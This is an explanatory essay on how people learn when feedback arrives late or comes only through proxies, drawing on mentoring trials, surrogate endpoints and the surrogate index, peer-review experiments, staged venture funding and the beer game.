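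### Mentors assigned at random

A committee of the American Economic Association ran its mentoring workshops for women in junior academic posts as a randomised trial. Chance decided who got a mentor, so any difference in ability between the women who did and those who didn't was accidental. At the workshops, the women worked in small groups with senior economists, who commented on their papers and gave career advice.

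*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) reported that after five years, women who attended the mentoring workshop in 2004 averaged three more publications and 0.4 more grants from the main federal research agencies than the control group. They were also 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top-tier outlet. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) found that women offered the workshop were more likely to have stayed in academia and to have tenure at one of the world's top 30 or 50 institutions for economics.

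So mentoring worked, and selection can't explain the effect. But a workshop lasting a couple of days seems too short to teach anyone much research judgement. The women may have gained more from the people they met, or from learning how journals and tenure committees work.

*Mentors or Teachers?* (Brooks, Donovan and Johnson, 2018) compared mentoring with formal teaching for women who had run very small businesses for less than five years in Dandora, a crowded settlement on the edge of Nairobi. Of 372 women, 124 got a mentor, 129 got classes and 119 got neither, according to J-PAL's *Local Mentorship and Business Training to Increase Profits among Microenterprises in Kenya*. The mentors were older women with successful businesses in the same trade, and each was paid about $10 for a month of weekly meetings. The classes were four two-hour sessions on subjects like accounting and marketing,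 taught by staff from a leading Kenyan university.

Over the following year, women with mentors earned 20 per cent more profit than the control group, while the classes made almost no difference. In an earlier version of the paper (Brooks, Donovan and Johnson, 2017), the mentored women were earning about $10 a week more than the control group after four months and about $9 more after seven. The advantage had disappeared by the twelfth month.

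Most of the gain seems to have come from cheaper supplies. In the control group, 62 per cent of owners changed suppliers during the study, and mentoring raised that by 19 percentage points. Mentored women didn't charge more for their main product, so the extra profit on each sale must have come from lower costs. Owners who took classes started keeping better records, but J-PAL reports that this effect disappeared within four months.

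Suppliers change quickly in Dandora, so a tip about a cheap one soon goes out of date. After a year, 45 per cent of the pairs were still meeting, and those women earned 55 per cent more than the women whose meetings had stopped, although the two groups had started with nearly identical profits. The pairs that continued weren't chosen at random. But the mentor usually ended the meetings, and earlier changes in a woman's profits didn't predict whether her meetings would continue, so it is unlikely that the pairs lasted only where business was already improving.

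These women were getting good answers from someone else. If they had learned how to find a good supplier themselves, the gain should have lasted after the meetings ended. Similarly, a strategist whose mentor vetoes bad markets could look skilled for years, and the lack of skill would show only after the mentor retired.

### Grading the decision instead of the result

A mentor who wants to improve a pupil's judgement can comment on how the pupil reached a decision, without waiting to see how it turned out. Suppose a good way of choosing markets succeeds 60 per cent of the time and a poor one 50 per cent, and a strategist has no idea which one they are using. A single success raises the probability that it is the good one from 50 to only 55 per cent. A mentor who watches the decision, and who can tell good methods from poor ones 80 per cent of the time, can raise it to 80 per cent the same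 day. The strategist would need eight successes in a row to reach that level from results alone, which would take a whole career.

Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, tested feedback of this kind with an automated tutor. People moved a spider three steps across a web, gaining or losing money at each step. The amounts were hidden, but before moving, people could pay $1 to reveal the amount at any location. They could gain at most $12 from the first two steps combined, but could gain or lose as much as $48 on the last. The best strategy was therefore to check the end points first and, after finding $48, to move there without checking the amounts along the way.

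Because the researchers had designed the game, they could calculate the value of every possible click, much as a value function gives the value of every stage of a project. The tutor compared each click with the best one available:

loss = value of the best click − value of the click the person made

The person had to wait longer after a larger loss, and the screen showed where they should have looked. Anyone who moved without looking had to wait 42 seconds. A second group got feedback on their moves instead, with a similar penalty and a message such as "You should have moved left". A third group practised without feedback. Everyone then played without help. In the scores below, 0 is what random choices would earn and 100 is the best possible score or close to it.

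| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight planning | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Flight planning a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

Feedback on moves came as promptly as feedback on planning, but people learned nothing measurable about the game from it. The tutor judged each move knowing all the hidden amounts, so someone could plan perfectly, find $48 and go to it, and still be told that another route would have paid a few dollars more. Reviewers make the same mistake in a post-mortem when they condemn a sensible launch because it failed. Being told to go left also doesn't help someone decide where to look next time.

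People who got feedback on their planning looked at an end point first in 98 per cent of the test rounds, compared with about 65 per cent in the other groups. This habit accounted for their entire advantage. It carried over less well to the road trip, a task that looked quite different but rewarded the same strategy. Their lead over the group with feedback on moves was too small in that task to rule out chance.

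In a further experiment, Callaway and colleagues tested the penalty and the information about what to do, both separately and together. Neither helped by itself. The score was 76 with no feedback, 78 with only the penalty and 72 with only the information, but 88 with both. If mentoring is similar, a pupil needs to feel that a choice was wrong and also see what a better one would have been.

Unlike any mentor, the tutor knew the right answer. A mentor's opinion of how the strategist chose a market is only as good as the mentor's own idea of how to choose one.

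### Feedback that lowers performance

Even accurate feedback can harm performance. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who didn't. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but worsened it in more than a third of the comparisons.

In Kluger and DeNisi's explanation, feedback shows people a gap between their work and a standard. People can close the gap by trying harder or changing their approach, but they can also lower the standard, decide that the feedback is wrong, or give up. Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback becomes less effective as it draws attention from the task to the self. Praise and threats to self-esteem both weakened its effect. Feedback worked better when it showed people the correct solution or how much they had improved since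 their last attempt.

A manager who hears in an annual review that she isn't a natural leader doesn't learn what to do differently, and may spend the week thinking about her character. She could act on being told that she interrupted three junior colleagues in the planning meeting. Callaway's tutor gave this kind of feedback about specific behavior, which may be one reason it worked. The tutor was also a computer, and people may find it easier to take criticism from a computer than from someone who will later write their reference.

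### How researchers say they teach research taste

Research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches will prove worthwhile, is close to the judgement the biologist wants from her mentor. Some skilled researchers have described how they try to teach it, but no trial has tested their methods.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who studies the inner workings of neural networks, published a list called *Research Taste Exercises*. In one exercise, a junior researcher writes down research ideas, asks a mentor to score each from 1 to 10, and then discusses the scores they disagree about. The mentor can score all the ideas over lunch, while trying out any one of them might take months.

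In a 2025 series of posts on his research process, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, compared learning research taste to training a neural network. People learn fairly quickly to choose well which experiment to run next, for example, because the results arrive within hours or days. Judgement about whole projects develops more slowly. He advises junior researchers to predict what their mentor will say before asking, and to look into the reasons when their prediction is wrong.

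That advice resembles temporal-difference learning, with the mentor supplying the later, better estimate. If the biologist expects her mentor to rate an idea 8 and the mentor rates it 3, she can learn from the error of −5 that same day. At ten ideas a month, she would get 120 ratings a year.

But those verdicts teach her to predict her mentor. Suppose the mentor's scores correlate at 0.5 with how projects turn out, and after two years of practice her scores correlate at 0.9 with the mentor's. If her remaining disagreements with the mentor are just noise, her scores will correlate at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 with the results. More practice of this kind can't take her above 0.5, and the same limit would apply to a model trained on the mentor's scores to judge research. To do better than her mentor, she needs evidence the mentor lacks, or reasons she can check for herself.

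Nobody seems to have measured that 0.5 for real mentors. Researchers with good taste may also credit their taste to exercises they happened to do, while people who did the same exercises and never developed taste are unlikely to publish advice.

### Judgement formed under other conditions

A mentor's judgement depends on the conditions they learned it in. Suppose the biologist's mentor trained in the early 2000s, when sequencing a human genome cost tens of millions of dollars. The mentor learned to settle on one gene before sequencing anything, and saw laboratories that didn't do this run out of money. Sequencing a genome now costs a few hundred dollars, so the same caution could lead the mentor to reject the biologist's best idea.

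People don't easily notice when a strategy they have learned no longer fits. In another experiment by Callaway and colleagues, people who had been taught to look at the end points first kept doing so in a game where it had no particular advantage.

If the mentor says "don't sequence everything, because you can't afford it", the biologist can look up the price and see that the reason is out of date. She can't check a score of 3 out of 10 this way, or a feeling for good problems that the mentor has never put into words. The mentor may be no quicker to notice that the advice is out of date, because projects begun after sequencing became cheap take years to produce results.

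## Early results that stand in for the final one

A proxy milestone is an early, observable result that someone treats as if it were the final outcome. People often treat an accepted paper, a research grant or a good first year of sales this way. These results arrive long before the final outcome, and they don't depend on what one mentor remembers about earlier projects. A university uses a proxy milestone when it promotes the biologist for her publications. The biologist also uses one if she takes the same publications as proof that she chose a good question.

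### When a substitute is good enough

Researchers who run cancer trials face the same problem, because it can take many years to see how long patients live. They often measure something earlier, such as whether tumours shrink. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion for such substitutes. A measurement counts as a surrogate only if a valid test for a difference between treatments on that measurement is also a valid test for a difference on the final outcome. In practice, once doctors know how a patient's tumour has responded, knowing which drug the patient took should tell them nothing more about the risk of death:

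risk of death, given tumour response and drug = risk of death, given tumour response

The tumour response must also predict death, so that a difference in response means something for survival.

An early result can correlate with the final one and still be a poor substitute for it. Patients whose tumours shrink may generally live longer, but if a new drug has life-threatening side effects, the patients who take it will die sooner than doctors would predict from tumour shrinkage alone.

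A measurement can therefore be valid for one comparison but not for another. In one of Prentice's examples, blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs. The strategist could reasonably use first-year sales to compare two sales teams that charge the same price, but not to compare a launch at full price with a launch at a discount.

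The criterion is hard to meet. Prentice considers whether a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer could stand in for death from breast cancer in screening trials. "Advanced" would have to be defined broadly enough that women without the diagnosis faced almost no risk, but narrowly enough that, among women with the diagnosis, screened women were no less likely to die than unscreened women.

### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

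If a proxy has a correlation of 0.3 with the final outcome, how much it helps a learner depends on why the two are correlated.

The proxy may be a noisy reading of final quality, such as a hurried referee's score for a paper. A new habit that improves final quality raises the average reading by the same amount, but readings vary much more than final outcomes do, so the improvement is only 0.3 times as large relative to the variation. The number of observations needed is proportional to the inverse square of this ratio, so it takes 1/0.3² ≈ 11 readings to provide as much evidence as one final outcome.

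Alternatively, the habit's whole effect on the final outcome may pass through the proxy, as Prentice's criterion requires. Later luck then dilutes the effect. An improvement of one standard deviation in the proxy becomes only 0.3 standard deviations in the final outcome, so the learner needs about one-eleventh as many observations of the proxy as of the final outcome (0.3² = 0.09). The biologist's pilots were a proxy of this kind. Their correlation with final success was about 0.53, and 0.53² × 1,370 projects gives the figure of about 385 pilots.

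The strategist who wanted to detect a rise in the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent needed about 388 projects with each habit. Twenty quarterly readings fit into the five years that each project takes:

| What the strategist observes | Observations with each habit | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes | 388 | 3,880 years |
| Noisy readings of final quality | about 4,300 | about 2,150 years |
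| A step that carries the whole effect | 35 | 17.5 years |

In five years, the strategist would get the equivalent of about two final outcomes from the noisy readings and about 220 from the step. Because the correlation is 0.3 in both cases, the strategist needs an experiment or some knowledge of how the market works to tell which kind of proxy they have.

These figures assume that each reading comes from a new decision with its own luck. If all twenty come from the same project, they can at best reveal that project's result early. If their errors are independent, their average would have a correlation of about 0.81 with the result, but it would still be evidence from one project.

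They also assume that the proxy is unbiased. For an average of n independent readings:

expected squared error = bias² + variance/n

Suppose the new habit makes no difference to final success, but it includes a launch discount that raises every reading by 0.3 standard deviations. With 20 readings, this bias contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the mean squared error and noise contributes 1/20 = 0.05. With 2,000 readings, noise contributes only 0.0005, but bias still contributes 0.09. The strategist would probably have doubts after 20 readings, but after 2,000 would be almost certain that the habit improves final success, even though it doesn't.

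### Combining several early results

A single proxy rarely carries the whole effect of a decision. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into one prediction. They need two sets of data. One is an experiment that has produced early results but no final ones. The other is a set of older records with both early and final results, which don't need to show who received the treatment. From the older records, they estimate the final outcome that usually follows a given set of early results:

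index = expected final outcome, given the early results and the person's background

estimated effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it

The simplest way to estimate the effect on a final result is to multiply the effect on each early result by that result's weight in the prediction and add up the products. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 0.2 standard deviations and reading scores by 0.1. If, in older records, a rise of one standard deviation goes with graduation rates that are 6 percentage points higher for maths and 4 for reading, the estimated effect on graduation is 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6 percentage points.

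This works under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** The people who received the treatment were otherwise comparable to those who didn't. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** The early results together meet Prentice's criterion. Smaller classes might violate it by improving social skills that tests don't measure.
- **Comparability.** The same early results lead to the same final outcome in the experiment as in the older records.

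Several early results together can stand in for the final one more plausibly than a single result can. Clicks on an advertisement may predict purchases when the advertisement is informative, but clickbait also gets clicks from people who don't want the product. Measuring how long people spend on the seller's website as well would help distinguish the two kinds of advertisement.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work. In the late 1980s, a randomised trial in Riverside assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. To see whether they could have estimated this effect sooner, the researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and built their index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

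| Early data used | Estimate if the early effect lasts | Estimate from the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, and the early gain was large but shrank over the years. Anyone who assumed after six quarters that the early gain would last would have overestimated the programme's effect by more than 80 per cent. The index was already close to the true effect by then, seven and a half years before the trial's final results.

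This is an impressive result, but the test was easier than it looks because the six early quarters made up one-sixth of the final outcome, average employment over all 36 quarters. Comparability also failed a statistical test. Among people with the same early results and background, those in Riverside ended up with employment about one percentage point lower than those elsewhere. The estimate also relies heavily on surrogacy. Without that assumption, the six quarters of data are compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

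*Estimating long term treatment effects* applied the method to nine long-running trials in development economics. On average, the index underestimated benefits by 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because the early data missed some of the ways the programmes helped. But its standard errors were only 52 per cent as large as those from the actual long-term outcomes. If those figures held everywhere, the index would be more accurate on average than the long-term outcomes whenever their standard error was above about 0.06 standard deviations. The evidence on whether the bias grows with a longer wait was inconclusive.

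Some companies use the surrogate index to make decisions. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a business wanted to increase revenue from customers over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the business's existing approach. After the first month of data, however, the surrogate index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that running more, shorter tests was probably worth the loss of reliability.

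Even with plenty of data, a proxy can improve while the final outcome gets worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change could make customers more engaged on average while driving more of them away. Suppose 800 loyal subscribers watch two hours more a week and 200 wavering ones watch one hour less. Average viewing rises by 1.4 hours, but the loyal subscribers would have stayed anyway, and some of the wavering ones now cancel.

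A company with many customers can find such a mistake within a year or two and correct its index. The strategist enters a new country every few years and has no comparable records. The strategist has to base any weights for early sales, complaints and refills on other companies' launches or on judgement. Even the six-quarter index depended on nine years of employment data from people in three other places.

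### Accepted papers and funded grants

For a researcher, the most familiar proxy is the verdict of other researchers. In 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested how consistent those verdicts were. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the experiment, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs. They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees:

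| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with roughly a quarter if both had chosen at random. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that when the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, a different committee would again have changed about half of the accepted papers.

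Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. More reviewers would average out some of that noise, but two committees can agree perfectly and still choose badly, as they would if both judged papers by counting references.

Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the scores predicted citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between a paper's score and its citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted the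 citations of accepted papers better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because clear papers are easier to review and to use.

Grant reviewers seem to do better. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks panels of scientists to score applications and generally funds the best-scoring ones first. Among more than 130,000 projects it funded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 14 per cent fewer related patents and 19 per cent fewer papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. These differences remained after allowing for the applicant's publication record, previous grants and institution, so the panels weren't simply rewarding reputation.

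The two sets of results are closer than they appear. The average grant in the NIH data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15 per cent drop is about 43 citations, or 0.08 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08. A later analysis of the grants with the best scores likewise found that scores accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. A correlation of 0.08 is easy to detect with more than 130,000 grants, but Cortes and Lawrence could not have distinguished it from zero with 414 papers.

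Some of the conflict remains. The NIH panels were especially good at telling excellent applications from very good ones, which the conference reviewers apparently could not do with papers. The panels judged proposals and people rather than finished papers, but neither comparison shows which of these differences matters.

A correlation of 0.08 can be valuable to a funder choosing among thousands of applications, because small average gains add up, but it is nearly useless to one scientist. If a score is a noisy measure of a project's eventual citations, the biologist would need about 150 scores to learn as much as from one citation count. Citations are also only a proxy for whether findings hold up, both for her and for any AI system trained to judge research from them.

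When an application scores close to the cut-off, the funding decision is even less informative to the applicant than the score. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact*, compared early-career scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant with others who narrowly won one. A near miss made scientists more likely to leave, with a more than 10 per cent chance of permanently leaving the NIH system. But those who stayed outperformed the narrow winners in the long run. Kellogg Insight's *Early Career Failures Can Make You Stronger in the Long Run* reports that the near-miss group was more likely to publish highly cited papers over the following five years.

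This could happen without anyone improving. If a tenth of a group leaves, and those people would have produced no hits, the average for the rest is 11 per cent higher than it would have been for the whole group (1/0.9 = 1.11). Wang and colleagues think this kind of screening doesn't explain the whole advantage, and that the setback itself improved the work of those who persevered.

Their result is compatible with the evidence that better scores predict better research. Near misses and narrow wins have almost the same score, so the panels barely distinguished between them. The two groups did differ in funding and in the verdict they received, and either difference could have changed what the scientists did next. If the biologist narrowly misses a grant, she has little reason to think less of her research question than if she had narrowly won. She can learn more from the reviewers' specific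 criticisms, if she can check them.

### Founders who test their ideas early

Founders can often choose which early results to collect. Suppose a founder believes that small shops will pay for software that predicts what they need to order. If she shows it to shopkeepers and asks whether they like it, they will probably be encouraging, if only to be polite. The business needs shops that are willing to pay, so a better test is to ask 50 shopkeepers for a deposit, having decided beforehand to drop the idea if fewer than ten agree.

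Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, tested whether founders could learn to work this way. Their randomised trial followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. All the founders attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether an idea was feasible. One group also learned to explain why their idea should work, turn that explanation into hypotheses and test them rigorously, while the other group relied on intuition to assess their ideas. The founders who had learned to test hypotheses performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but were no more likely to drop out.

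Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) then combined four trials with a total of 759 firms. In this larger sample, the training did make founders more likely to abandon their ideas. It also seemed to lead them to make a few major changes of direction, rather than none or many.

Because both groups in the first trial learned to seek feedback, the difference between them probably came from how they interpreted it. This is some of the best evidence that people can learn to interpret early results. But the trials can't show whether the founders interpreted those results correctly, because abandoning an idea is an improvement only if the idea was bad, and nobody observes how an abandoned idea would have done. A firm's performance over a year is also only a proxy for whether it lasts.

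### Buying information in stages

Venture capitalists usually fund young companies in rounds instead of all at once. Each round pays for work that shows whether the next one is worthwhile.

Suppose a company needs £10 million and has a 10 per cent chance of becoming worth £80 million to its investor. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. Investing everything now has an expected value of 0.1 × 80 − 10 = −£2 million. But if the first £1 million pays for a prototype, the investor can wait to see whether it works before providing the other £9 million. Say that a quarter of prototypes work, that 40 per cent of companies with a working prototype succeed, and that none of the others do. The overall chance of success is still 0.25 × 0.4 = 10 per cent, but the expected value is now:

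−1 + 0.25 × (0.4 × 80 − 9) = £4.75 million

The investor saves an average of £6.75 million per company by not spending a further £9 million on each of the three-quarters whose prototypes fail. The founder also learns something important after spending a tenth of the money.

The information loses most of its value if founders learn to pass the test without building anything that works. Suppose a further 50 per cent of all companies can stage a convincing demonstration, so that 75 per cent now pass. Three times as many companies pass but no more of them succeed, so the chance of success after passing falls from 40 to 13.3 per cent. The expected value falls to −1 + 0.75 × (0.133 × 80 − 9), or about £0.25 million.

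A funding round is a more ambiguous milestone than a prototype. Companies need money to survive, so raising it is a real step towards success. But a founder may be wrong to treat a new round as independent confirmation, because the new investors may have relied on the same demonstration or on earlier investors' decision to invest.

### When the measure replaces the goal

Managers can act as if a measure of a strategy were the strategy itself without intending to deceive anyone, unlike a founder who stages a demonstration knowing that the prototype doesn't work. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call the managers' mistake surrogation. In their experiments, people were more prone to it when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several.

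Suppose the water-filter company's strategy is to reach households without clean water, and it pays the strategist a bonus for each shop that stocks the filter. The strategist might knowingly sign up shops that will never sell one to get the bonus. The problem is harder to spot if the strategist has surrogated. The strategist then sincerely believes that 500 shops mean good distribution, and may keep adding shops to raise the count after the company ends the bonus.

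Surrogation matters for learning because it changes how the strategist judges their own work. Someone who is only gaming the measure still knows what good distribution looks like and can aim for it when the incentives change. A strategist who has surrogated will feel pleased at each new shop and will learn to sign up more of them. Paying for refills and repeat orders as well would make this mistake harder to sustain, for much the same reason that several early results make a surrogate index more reliable.

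### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Some questions have no useful milestones. People who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century will not live to see the result. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose using other people's forecasts as a proxy for the outcome. They recruit forecasters with strong records on questions that have already been settled, divide them into separate teams, and reward each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median forecast.

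If the others are skilled and doing their best, a forecaster's best guess about their answer should be close to their own best guess about the truth. But any shared answer would earn the reward. Three forecasters who all answered zero without thinking would score as well as three who all did careful research and answered 500 million deaths. Karger and colleagues show that the lazy answer stops being attractive if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the work, and expects careful research to lead everyone to the same figure. Forecasters could also cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend on the other team, so the organisers should keep the teams anonymous.

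The method also discourages forecasters from using information that only they have. Suppose one of them has read an important article in a language few people know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, so the forecaster should use it. With a team of five, the chance would be 59 per cent, and the forecaster might do better to ignore the article.

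Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. In June 2021, 1,284 people made forecasts about things like COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather on the last day of the month. Some could win a prize for coming close to the outcome, some for coming close to an expert panel's forecasts, and some only by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for those in the lottery. On a second measure, which accounted for people's stated uncertainty, rewarding them for matching the panel worked slightly less well than rewarding them for accuracy.

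People therefore seem to try about as hard to predict what good forecasters will say as to predict events. Scoring people against other forecasts could save a lot of time, because the scores can be ready as soon as everyone has answered. *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and the original tournament needed nine months to collect enough answers.

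But the experiment covered less than four weeks, so it doesn't show that the panel would be accurate about the next century. Like a pupil who learns to predict a mentor, a forecaster can only learn what the panel already believes. If both teams wrongly expect pandemics to become rarer, a forecaster who correctly disagrees will lose points and probably learn to stop disagreeing.

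## Where late feedback defeats learning

A person can receive feedback every week for forty years and be no better at the job by the end. To find out whether people really learn long-horizon work, it helps to separate four claims that are easy to confuse:

1. People hold jobs whose results take years to arrive.
2. Some of them get better results than others.
3. They get better results as they gain experience.
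4. They improve because of the feedback they receive.

The existence of strategy jobs doesn't show that people can do them well, because a firm has to put someone in charge of strategy either way. One strategist may outperform another through luck or through talent they had before starting the job. A strategist's results may also improve without learning, for instance because senior people get bigger budgets and better staff.

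### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuition was often right. They expected to disagree about when to trust intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that two conditions must be met. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right, as it is in other kinds of self-assessment.

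Nurses in newborn intensive care units can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before its blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified a range of cues, some of them not yet in the medical literature. The nurses had seen many sick babies, and they soon found out whether they had been right.

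Warfare is a borderline case. Kahneman and Klein group it with poker as an environment that is uncertain but still has valid cues, because the best moves reliably improve the chance of success. A poker player can learn those moves over thousands of hands, but a general may fight only two or three wars, which is little practice even if the cues are valid. Founders are probably in much the same position.

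The same person may also meet the conditions in one task but not in another. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will do well commercially but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced, because the price already reflects what the public knows. Kahneman thinks this unevenness helps explain overconfidence. Professionals often get ample feedback on short-term judgements, while feedback on long-term failures is late, sparse and ambiguous. A strategist who is usually right about next quarter's sales may therefore feel just as sure about a market ten years from now.

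The psychologist Robin Hogarth drew a related distinction between kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked ones, where it is absent or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) recounts his example of someone in a kind environment, a meteorologist. His example of a wicked one was an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he gave them the disease, and each new case would have made him more confident.

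Hiring falls between the two. Suppose a manager hires 20 of 100 applicants, and 14 of the 20 do well. That feedback is accurate and arrives within a year or so. But if 70 of the 100 would have done well, the manager chose no better than chance, and can't find that out from the records of the 20.

Even when people fail to learn in such places, there may be something to learn. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with statistical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. People have trouble finding weak cues and use them inconsistently, whereas a rule gives the same answer to the same case every time.

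### Ordering beer with a four-week delay

Experimenters can measure how much delay harms decisions more precisely in a game, because they can work out what a good player would have achieved. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987; final version published 1989) analysed a game in which four people run a brewery's supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week, each player ships beer to the player below and orders more from the player above, and an order usually takes at least four weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case that a player owes but can't supply costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks, then eight a week until the end.

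Sterman had records of 48 games and kept the 11 with few accounting errors. Their 44 players included students and senior executives. On average, a team's costs were ten times as high as those of a simulated benchmark, which used a simple ordering rule and only the information the players had. However, Sterman found the best settings for that rule by trying many of them on the same game, so a team playing for the first time had little chance of matching it. The tenfold gap therefore exaggerates how badly the teams played, but the pattern of their mistakes shows that much of the gap was avoidable.

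The players' main mistake was to forget about beer they had already ordered but not yet received. Sterman estimated that they took account of only about a third of it. Suppose the factory's manager is 30 cases short and orders two-thirds of the shortage each week. New beer takes three weeks to arrive, so a manager who ignores earlier orders will order 20 cases a week for three weeks, or 60 in all, before the first 20 arrive. One real player ordered this way and ended up with nearly three times as much stock as intended.

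After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a wave, with demand climbing to a peak and then collapsing. Customer demand had followed no such pattern, and the players had created the wave through their own orders. Many thought they would do better next time if they could forecast demand, so the experience had led them to focus on the wrong skill. In a later version of the game, Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told every player the range of likely demand in advance, and the swings in orders persisted.

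Each of Sterman's teams played the game once, for about 36 simulated weeks. Their results show how badly people can misread delayed feedback on a first attempt, but the teams might have improved if they had played fifty times. A strategist who enters a new country every five years won't get that much practice.

### Early losses that hide later gains

Delay does more damage when the best decision makes things worse at first. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, studied this with simulated learners instead of people. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, describes the set-up in detail. Each learner divides 100 units of effort among three activities, over and over for 240 periods, and tries to increase the payoff:

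payoff = a^(1/2) × b^(1/3) × c^(1/6)

Here a, b and c are the amounts of effort the learner puts into each activity. The best division is 50, 33.3 and 16.7. The task is easy because any learner who keeps moving towards higher payoffs will eventually reach this division.

The researchers tried four ways of learning. The simplest learner repeats whatever has produced high payoffs. The most sophisticated knows the form of the equation above and only has to estimate the exponents from its records. When effort affected the payoff immediately, all four averaged between 94 and almost 100 per cent of the best possible payoff. The researchers then delayed the effect of the most important activity by up to 16 periods, while the learners went on assuming that it was immediate. As the delay grew, all four eventually did worse than a learner that picked a division of effort at random and kept it, which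 averaged 74.5 per cent. Many learners settled on a poor division and stopped experimenting because every small change seemed to lower the payoff.

According to the 2009 paper, all four learners still found the best division if they judged the length of the delay correctly, and the harm came from misjudging it. But according to the earlier version, even a correct estimate can leave some learners with stale evidence. A learner that finds out today which way it should have moved three periods ago may have moved somewhere else since.

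The paper's main example is a factory manager, and invented numbers can illustrate the trap. Suppose a plant makes 100 units a month, and the manager moves a tenth of the working hours from production to improving the process. Output immediately falls to 90. After a year, the improvements raise output per hour by 30 per cent, so the plant makes 90 × 1.3 = 117 units a month. It loses 12 × 10 = 120 units in the first year and then gains 17 a month, so it is ahead overall from the twentieth month.

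The manager, however, expects results within three months. Output is still 90 at that point, so the manager cancels the programme and output immediately returns to 100. The programme now looks like a waste of time, and cancelling it looks like a good decision. Cutting maintenance misleads the manager in the same way, because output rises immediately and the machines break down later, when there is something more recent to blame.

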